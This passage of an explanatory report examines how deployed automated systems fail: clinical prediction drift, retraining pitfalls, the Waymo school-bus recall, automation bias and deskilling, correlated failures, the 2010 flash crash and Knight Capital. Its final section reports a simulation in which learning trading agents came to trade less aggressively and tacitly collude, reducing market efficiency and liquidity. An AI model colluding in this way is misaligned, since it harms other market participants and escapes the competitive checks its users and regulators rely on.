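The study measured ranking (the AUC) and calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match the actual rates. With good calibration, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. Each cell gives three figures, in order, for the tests before deployment, the first six months of use, and the period after that.

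| System | AUC | Calibration slope | Wait for the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1 to 3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3 to 14 days |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| Risk from CT and MRI scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7 to 30 days |

In the sepsis model's first six months, the AUC fell by only 0.01 while the calibration slope fell by 0.13. Taken alone, a slope of 0.69 would mean that patients with a predicted risk of 90% had a true risk of about 82%, and those with a predicted risk of 2% had a true risk of about 6%. A hospital that sends a doctor whenever the predicted risk passes a fixed threshold would then send doctors to too many or too few patients, even if the model still ranked patients well by risk.

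Changes in patients' demographics had little connection with the decline. Calibration fell most when more inputs, such as recent vital signs and laboratory results, were missing or late. If a nurse records a patient's blood pressure an hour later, the model can receive different inputs for the same patient. The link between these input problems and calibration is an association, and the study has one author and covers four anonymous systems at one organisation, so it can't show how common such decline is.

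Other models have kept more of their accuracy. One that predicts death after surgery lost only a modest amount in live use, according to *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality*. One study found that 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets degraded over time, but *High Time for Pathology AI* warns that this figure is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade.

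### How organisations detect drift

Organisations can monitor a model's inputs, its outputs or the eventual outcomes. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* explains that each method misses something. The review also finds that American and European regulators encourage monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline in performance.

To monitor inputs, software compares recent values of each feature with those in the training data. This can reveal covariate shift on the day it begins, but it can miss concept drift. In March 2020, for example, the temperature and the day of the week were ordinary, and only the demand that followed was unusual. Counting missing and late inputs is also quick, and in Kopanitsa's study these counts rose before or alongside the loss of calibration.

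Monitoring a sepsis model's outputs can show that it now flags 9% of patients instead of 5%. Staff then have to find out whether bad data caused the increase or more patients have sepsis.

Only outcomes show directly whether the predictions are right, and they arrive late. Suppose a clinic's model predicts a 10% risk for a group of patients, but their true risk has risen to 13%. With *n* patients, the standard error of the observed rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / *n*). The 3-point difference equals two standard errors when *n* is 400, and even then the clinic has about an even chance of observing a gap that large. If it sees 20 such patients a week, it needs 20 weeks to collect the cases and perhaps another eight for the last diagnoses, which is more than six months in total.

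Investigating smaller differences would give earlier warnings but more false alarms. A team that makes a separate check each week and investigates every difference of two standard errors or more will have two or three false alarms a year for each measure. With 20 measures, that is about one a week, and staff may begin to ignore them.

Whether a model's decline is noticed also depends on the measure used to monitor it. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model trained on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 on the next six years of records. The model's average error in the number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Its average AUC also rose slightly, from 0.860 to 0.875, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have thought the model was improving.

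### How updates and retraining introduce new faults

Retraining on recent data is the obvious response to drift, and it often works. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared a fixed model with one retrained every week. Between 2019 and 2024 the fixed model's AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.799, while the retrained model's fell only from 0.851 to 0.838. Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly. But this was a simulation on past records, so the predictions could not affect anyone's care.

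Retraining a hospital's model on new data can make it worse if its alerts have already changed patients' outcomes. Suppose patients with certain signs have a 40% risk of sepsis, and an alert leads to treatment that cuts the risk to 10%. In the new data, only 10% of these patients develop sepsis. A model retrained on those data predicts a 10% risk and stops sending the alert, so the risk goes back to 40%. Kopanitsa warns that the same effect makes it hard to audit a model that is already influencing treatment. A hospital can reduce the problem by recording which patients received treatment because of an alert, though it still has to estimate what would have happened to them without it.

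Retraining can also make a temporary change look permanent. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) tested year-ahead forecasts for France and Germany. When the model was updated with data from the spring 2020 lockdowns, its forecasts stayed unrealistically low for much of the following year. Adding the lockdown dates to the model returned its forecasts to a normal level outside the lockdowns, but a forecaster in April 2020 would not have known when later lockdowns would start and end.

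An update meant to improve one part of a system can cause a fault in another. In September 2025 Waymo widely deployed new robotaxi software with a different method for predicting what other road users intend to do. The cars already had a feature that stopped them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The new predictions changed the inputs to that feature, so a car waiting for a stopped school bus could treat itself as being in the way and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo gave this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator.

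The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October after noticing an increase in such events, and the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. It issued a formal recall in December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered the fix sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

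Officials in Austin said that at least three more cars had passed school buses after the November fix, according to The Washington Times (2025). In a later case, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote employee a question about whether the bus had active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, according to preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. Testing the fix alone would not have found this problem, because the car had stopped correctly and a person gave the wrong answer.

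*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends retraining a model only after staff have found the cause of a decline in its performance, and keeping a plan for returning to the previous version. Finding the cause first is sensible because, if a laboratory has started sending results late, fixing the delay may be safer than retraining the model to account for it.

### Can foundation models cope better?

Foundation models often lose less accuracy on unfamiliar inputs than models trained for one task, because their training data cover many more kinds of cases. An early example is CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model trained on images and their captions. CLIP and an older image classifier were both about 76% accurate on a standard set of photographs, but on sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP was 60% accurate and the older model 25%. Researchers found in 2022 that further training on a narrow task can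 remove some of this advantage.

Another advantage of current language models is that staff can describe a change in conditions to them in words. EDF's forecasting model had no input for a lockdown. A language model can read a government order closing offices and take it into account without retraining, although this does not make its forecast accurate enough for a control room.

Broad training helps least when the relevant facts do not exist yet. Past data could not have included how sellers would respond to Zillow's offers in 2021. Suppliers also replace their models regularly, so a hospital that rents one may see its system behave differently even though its patients and procedures are the same. Because developers rarely publish their full training data, outsiders often cannot tell whether a test case is new to the model.

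The hospital studies described here tested predictors built for particular tasks, so they provide little evidence about how a foundation model would perform over several years. To find out, a hospital could run a foundation model and a regularly retrained smaller model on the same patients for at least a year. It would need to record every version change and check both models' calibration each month as patient outcomes became known.

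## Why human supervisors miss the system's errors

The usual safeguard against a badly chosen target or a change in conditions is a person who checks the system's work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this safeguard is weaker than it looks. She was a psychologist writing about industrial control rooms, where the automation followed fixed rules. Designers automated the tasks they could specify and left the rest to the operator, who also had to watch the automation and take over if it failed. Operators usually take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal running, but automation gives them less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

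### Why a better system can bring little gain

Suppose a system makes an error in a share *e* of cases, and a reviewer catches a share *d* of those errors. The share of cases with an uncaught error is

*e* × (1 − *d*).

If the system errs in 5% of cases (*e*) and reviewers catch 80% of those errors (*d*), 1.0% of cases have an uncaught error. If a new version cuts *e* to 1% and reviewers still catch 80% of errors, that share falls to 0.2%. But if they catch 20%, it falls only to 0.8%, a reduction of a fifth, even though the system makes 80% fewer errors.

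When a system improves, reviewers can catch a smaller share of its errors even if they are as careful and capable as before. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the old version makes 40 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 38, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 2. They catch 40 of the 50 errors, or 80%. If the new version makes only the 10 subtle errors and reviewers still catch 2, their detection rate falls to 20%.

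Reviewers of the new version also check 500 cases for every error they find, compared with 25 for the old version. A manager who notices this may give each reviewer more cases per hour, which will probably lower *d* further.

Supervisors can also get worse at checking the system's answers because they defer to them, stop paying attention, lose the skill to judge or run out of time. These problems often occur together but have different remedies.

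### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it adequately. It can affect even someone who is alert, well trained and looking directly at the case.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how wrong suggestions affected 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, making the first 10 correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, even very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

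Radiologists may resist a false alarm from an AI better than a wrong category. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some healthy scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there. Very experienced readers called these scans clear just as often with the AI as without it, but inexperienced readers called them clear much less often when they used the AI.

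| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: AI right | Mammograms rated correctly: AI wrong | Healthy brain scans called clear: no AI | Healthy brain scans called clear: false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Each aneurysm figure rests on only 30 ratings, so the lack of any change among the most experienced readers may be partly due to chance. The mammography figures count wrong categories, and a reader can choose the wrong category without missing a cancer. The mammography suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time after a run of perfect ones, a harsher test than readers would face with most products. The study was an experiment, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

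AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a more recent study in which the share of cancers the typical radiologist found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye-tracking showed that the radiologists looked at these cases less closely. Some apparent deference to the AI may therefore be a lack of searching, because radiologists have less reason to look when the AI marks nothing.

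Five radiology societies wrote in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024) that recent studies cast doubt on a common argument for human review, which is that the person and the software will catch each other's mistakes. They also noted the opposite problem, in which people reject good advice because it came from an algorithm.

### Falling vigilance

Experiments published in 1950 found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that nobody can reliably watch for rare faults. She added that making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

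On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time it changed the label it discarded the earlier positions it needed to predict her path. It detected an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left. To prevent false alarms from causing sudden stops, Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking. The car sounded an alert and began to slow 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

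The software had been driving for 19 minutes when the car crashed. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency". It also criticised Uber, which had cut the crew of each car from two people to one a few months earlier and rarely checked on its operators. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, although psychologists had known about this kind of lapse for decades.

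Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its software was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking switched on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. A simple automatic backup would probably have done far more to protect her than the supervisor did. Millions of ordinary drivers still have to supervise driver-assistance systems as the operator did, without her training.

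### Who notices when the alarm fails?

Bainbridge argued that an automatic alarm has to watch for rare faults because people cannot. She then asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. A blackout in North America twenty years later showed how much this question matters.

The rule-based alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stalled at 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, according to the joint US-Canadian task force's 2004 report on that day's blackout. The operators' screens did not show that it had stopped. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major power lines sagged into trees and disconnected without triggering an alarm. A neighbouring company had telephoned at 2:32 about an earlier fault on one of these lines, but the operators saw no alarm on their own system and discounted the call. Computer staff restarted a failed server but did not check with the control room that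 the alarms were working again.

The operators began to realise that something was wrong with their alarms at about 3:42. At 4:06 another major line disconnected, and within minutes the failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, leaving about 50 million people without power. The task force found that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 might have prevented the wider collapse. The operators had the authority to do this, but for most of the afternoon they did not know they had a reason to.

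These operators were relying on a display that showed no alarms both when the grid was healthy and when the software had failed; they had not become bored with watching it. A lack of alarms can itself be a warning sign. If a control room usually gets six alarms an hour at random times, the chance of none in 50 minutes is below 1%. A program that checked for a regular signal from the alarm software could have alerted the staff much sooner. Bainbridge had recommended "alarms on alarms" where people must notice a rare event quickly, and had written that automatic systems should fail obviously.

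The same problem affects a hospital's sepsis model. If data stop reaching it and it sends no alerts, the ward looks much as it would on a day when no alerts were needed.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge warned that the first supervisors of an automated plant would rely on skills learned by running it by hand, which the next generation would not have. Colonoscopy has become the main test of whether something similar happens with AI. Software marks possible polyps on the video as the doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Trials have consistently found that doctors detect more adenomas while the AI is on, according to the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, although nobody yet knows whether this reduces deaths.

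In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using it at the end of 2021. The 19 experienced doctors in the study found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. With adjustment for differences such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after the centres began using AI.

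This was an observational study, so other changes could explain some or all of the fall. Critics pointed out that the doctors did 74% more colonoscopies in the later period (1,382, including those with AI), so they may have been tired or rushed. In the 734 colonoscopies with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, also lower than before the doctors had AI. Since AI normally raises detection, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the prompts and searched less actively, a habit that could fade quickly.

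Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did not find the same loss in a prospective trial in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

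| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for patients' characteristics, neither group performed significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. The inexperienced doctors improved only while using it.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were using AI for some patients and not others during the same weeks, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The trial did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to miss. Together, the studies make a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors look less likely than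 the Polish result did alone. They provide no evidence about doctors who train with AI from the start, the case that most worried Bainbridge.

### Lack of time

In the plants that Bainbridge described, operators came to work 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from automation without warning lacks that knowledge and must act on very little information. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds. She wrote that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

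People who approve an agent's actions one by one also have little time for each. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, a reviewer working eight hours without breaks has about 14 seconds per action. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, doubts that people can approve everything an agent does. Using the software's output also takes time. In the eye-tracking study, radiologists took 34 seconds to read a mammogram with four or more AI marks and 25 seconds to read one with none.

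Giving supervisors more time doesn't always solve the problem. Bainbridge argued that if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, the person can't check that it has followed its rules, only whether the answer looks acceptable. She added that a company that installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough has given the person monitoring it an impossible task.

### When a person and a system do better together

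The strongest evidence that combining people and AI can help comes from experiments that measured how well the person performed alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 such experiments from 2020 to 2023 and expressed the differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary.

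People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, it did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

One set of experiments used the same design, the same kind of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate each time. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

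A simple condition shows what a reviewer has to achieve. Let *f* be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. If all mistakes are equally bad, the reviewer improves accuracy only when

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

In the earlier example, with *e* at 5% and *d* at 80%, the reviewer helps as long as *f* is below about 4%. With *e* at 1% and *d* at 20%, *f* has to be below 0.2%, and very few people are that careful. The most experienced readers in the mammography experiment corrected 45.5% of wrong suggestions but also disagreed with 17.7% of the right ones. If they did the same with a real product, their review would raise accuracy only if the product was wrong more than 28% of the time.

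*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern for newer systems, in 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure uses only the 171 comparisons, out of 1,955, in which researchers had also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the details may be wrong. But the broad result agrees with the earlier analysis, which people did by hand on almost entirely different studies.

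These experiments mostly measure average performance on ordinary tasks, so they do not show that supervisors are useless. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she stops one disastrous payment. But such payments are rare, and people are especially bad at noticing rare events.

### An AI check on clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, reversed the usual arrangement by having software check clinicians' work. Its tool, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and reads clinicians' notes as they write them. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice they may open, and red for a serious problem they must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision. One clinician told Michigan Public that the tool had helped her find an infant's heart defect that she would have missed "on any other day".

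In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Independent doctors reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool.

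At first, the clinicians paid little attention to the tool. Korom and colleagues tracked how many visits ended with a red warning unresolved. For clinicians without the tool, it ran in the background and recorded the warnings it would have given. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, so the warnings were having little effect. The reduction in treatment errors in the first month was only 4%, too small to distinguish from chance. Penda then sped up the software, coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other.

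OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The doctors who judged the visits saw only the notes, so the tool may have improved the notes more than the care patients received. Pairs of doctors often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that measured outcomes for more than 9,000 patients at 16 Penda clinics over 14 days. Experts again judged the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans to be better with the tool, but treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result slightly favoured the tool, but it was consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

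The trial added no incentives to follow the warnings. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel thought their response unjustified in 72% of cases. This is nearly the reverse of automation bias, so an organisation can't assume its staff will tend to trust the software.

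### Which kinds of review have evidence behind them?

The best direct evidence from everyday practice is for software that checks a person's work, though so far it shows only fewer errors in written records. This approach has a plausible advantage over the usual arrangement, in which a person checks the software's work, because the clinician keeps practising and has to form a view before seeing the software's. None of these studies compared the two arrangements directly. The Nairobi results also suggest that the coaching and measurement mattered about as much as the model.

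Some evidence also supports dividing the work between people and AI. In the 2026 analysis, combinations in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task did better than other combinations. This finding was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. The Swedish breast-screening trial, which divided the reading between software and radiologists, is stronger evidence because it was randomised.

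Evidence for making reviewers more careful is weaker. The ASCO Post reports that Dratsch's team proposed showing radiologists how confident the AI is, teaching them how it reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. The 2024 analysis found that neither confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, which might be because newer models explain better. To counter lost skill, Bainbridge proposed that operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. That is sensible, but the colonoscopy studies did not test it.

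Whichever design an organisation chooses, it needs to know *d*, which it can measure by adding cases with known errors to the reviewers' queue. With 200 such cases, a measured detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers in advance that some cases are tests, and showing them afterwards which ones, should reduce that risk. The organisation also has to remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them.

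## How separate automated systems fail at the same time

Correlated failure is the failure of several systems at once, through a shared cause or through their effects on one another. It can happen even when each system has passed its own tests. A hospital can plant known errors in its reviewers' queue to measure how well they catch one system's mistakes, but it can't learn from this whether that system tends to fail on the same day as neighboring ones.

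### What testing one system leaves out

Suppose *n* agents each fail on a given day with probability *q*, and the correlation between the failures of any two is *r*. If *r* is 0, one agent's failure is no guide to another's, and if *r* is 1 they always fail together. On average a share *q* of the agents fails, whatever *r* is. The variance of that share is

*q*(1 − *q*)[1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*].

Each agent contributes a variance of *q*(1 − *q*), and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of *rq*(1 − *q*). Dividing the total by *n*² gives the formula. As *n* grows, the first term in the brackets approaches zero and the second approaches *r*, so adding more agents cannot reduce the variance below *rq*(1 − *q*).

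With *q* at 5%, the standard deviation of the share that fails is as follows.

| Number of agents | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8 points | 21.8 points |
| 10 | 6.9 points | 13.3 points |
| 100 | 2.2 points | 12.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 11.9 points |

At *r* = 0.3, ten thousand agents spread the risk about as well as three independent ones would.

If two automated agents each fail on 5% of days and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.25% of days. A correlation of 0.3 between their failures raises this to about 1.7%. Testing either agent alone gives a failure rate of 5% whether or not their failures are correlated. To measure the correlation, someone has to run both agents on the same cases and count the joint failures, which is awkward when the agents belong to competing firms.

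Two groups of agents with the same *q* and *r* can have very different worst days. Suppose that on 30% of days a shared supplier determines whether all 100 agents work or all fail, and on the other days they fail independently. Then *r* is 0.3, and all 100 fail together on 1.5% of days, or five or six times a year. Suppose instead that some days are harder than others for every agent. In one standard model of this case, with the same *q* and *r*, more than 20 agents fail on about 8% of days, but all 100 almost never fail together. A regulator would prepare differently for these two cases, and so needs to know what causes the correlation as well as how large it is.

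### Shared models and suppliers

If five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of the applicants who would have repaid, and their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse only one in 100,000 of these applicants. If they all use the same model, data and cut-off, all five will refuse one in ten. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, a refused applicant gains nothing by trying the other lenders. Real lenders fall somewhere between the two cases.

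In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) studied monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same algorithm. They proved that monoculture can make decisions worse on average even if the algorithm never breaks down and is more accurate than each organisation's own staff.

In a small version of their model, for example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. The firms pick in random order. Each firm's own staff rank the best applicant first 57% of the time, and a commercial algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of each firm's hire, with firm A's first.

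| | B uses its own staff | B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A uses its own staff | 1.241, 1.241 | 1.229, 1.277 |
| A uses the algorithm | 1.277, 1.229 | 1.236, 1.236 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms adopt the algorithm and end up slightly worse off than if neither had, because a mistake in the shared ranking affects both. If it puts the best applicant last, neither firm hires her, whereas with separate rankings the second firm might still notice her.

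The loss in this example is under half a percent, and it disappears if the algorithm is good enough. At 64% instead of 60%, both firms gain by sharing it. So monoculture probably does little harm in ordinary times, and the main argument against it is the risk of rare simultaneous failures.

Buying models from different developers may not prevent them from failing at the same time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, but the larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different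 companies.

This 60% is not a measurement of *r*, because it counts only the questions that both models got wrong. Some wrong answers are also tempting to anyone, including people. It is still bad news for a bank that plans to have one company's model check another's, since the second model is likeliest to approve exactly the mistakes that it would have made itself. (Errors that one agent hands to the next within a single workflow are a different problem.)

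Shared software can also take down systems that have nothing else in common. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed appointments and some banks' customers could not log in. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The failure did not involve a decision made by machine learning, but the update went to everyone at once, and AI companies often change their models in the same way. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that advanced AI is tying financial firms more closely together through common technologies and providers.

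### The flash crash of 2010

Systems with no shared parts can still fail together if each one reacts to the others. On 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down that day, fell about another 5% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The trading programs involved mostly followed fixed rules.

The two main American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account that September. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a falling market. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

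High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds, were among the first buyers. At about 2:41 they began selling what they had bought, while the fund's program was still selling. With few other buyers left, they traded largely with one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more.

All this trading counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster. If traders pass the same 1,000 contracts around ten times, the volume is 10,000, and a program set to sell 9% of volume sells another 900, although no new buyers have arrived. Other programs kept futures prices in line with the prices of the underlying shares, which spread the fall from one market to the other.

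At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the futures began to recover. Individual shares had a second crisis, because many firms' systems had paused automatically when prices moved too far. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together the pauses left some shares with almost no genuine offers to buy or sell. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent or at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

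Some have disputed that the fund's order caused the crash. The futures exchange objected that the order was a small part of the day's trading, and according to the regulators' figures, the program sold more than half of its contracts after the market had turned upwards. Kirilenko and colleagues, in a 2017 paper in the *Journal of Finance*, concluded that high-frequency traders worsened the crash but did not start it. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the next year. Economists who reconstructed the day's trading have since argued that his orders were unlikely to have caused the crash, and he had switched off his main program shortly before the steepest fall.

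People disagree mostly about what started the fall. They disagree much less about what happened afterwards, which is more useful to anyone testing a trading program. A 9% rule looks cautious when tested on recorded data because recorded volume doesn't respond to the program's own sales.

### Speed

A faster system does more damage before anyone can stop it. The loss from a fault is roughly the rate of loss multiplied by the time it takes to notice and stop the fault, and automation tends to increase the rate without shortening the time.

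On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician had copied new code to seven of the company's eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight stopped using in 2003, and that function was still on the eighth server. When customers' orders reached that server, it did not register that they had been filled and kept sending orders to the market. The system, which used no machine learning, turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

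Knight's staff spread the fault from one server to all eight while trying to fix it. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which made the old function run on those servers too. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the company had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so it would have lost some $50 million even if staff had found the right fix in five minutes.

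The speed of selling also matters when nothing has malfunctioned. In autumn 2022, British pension funds and insurers had to sell government bonds so quickly that the Bank of England stepped in to support the market. After conflict broke out in the Middle East in 2026, hedge funds sold about twice as much, according to the July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), and the market kept working. Adjusted for the bonds' sensitivity to interest rates, the 2022 sales were about 80% as large as those of 2026. The report attributes the different outcomes largely to timing, since the 2022 sales came within a single week and the 2026 sales were spread over a month. People made most of these decisions, so the comparison is evidence about markets rather than AI. It does suggest that agents could cause trouble by selling all at once what people would eventually have sold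 anyway.

The same applies to bank deposits. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned in November that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave less time to respond, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). An agent that moves its owner's savings to a safer bank overnight works as intended, but if a million agents did this on the same night, the result would be a bank run.

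### Trading agents that learn not to compete

Learning systems can also come to act together without sharing code or exchanging messages. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several informed traders used a simple learning algorithm. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how much profit each action brings in each situation, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. The traders learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition. Prices reflected the traders' information less well, and the market became less liquid, so it was harder for others to trade without moving the price.

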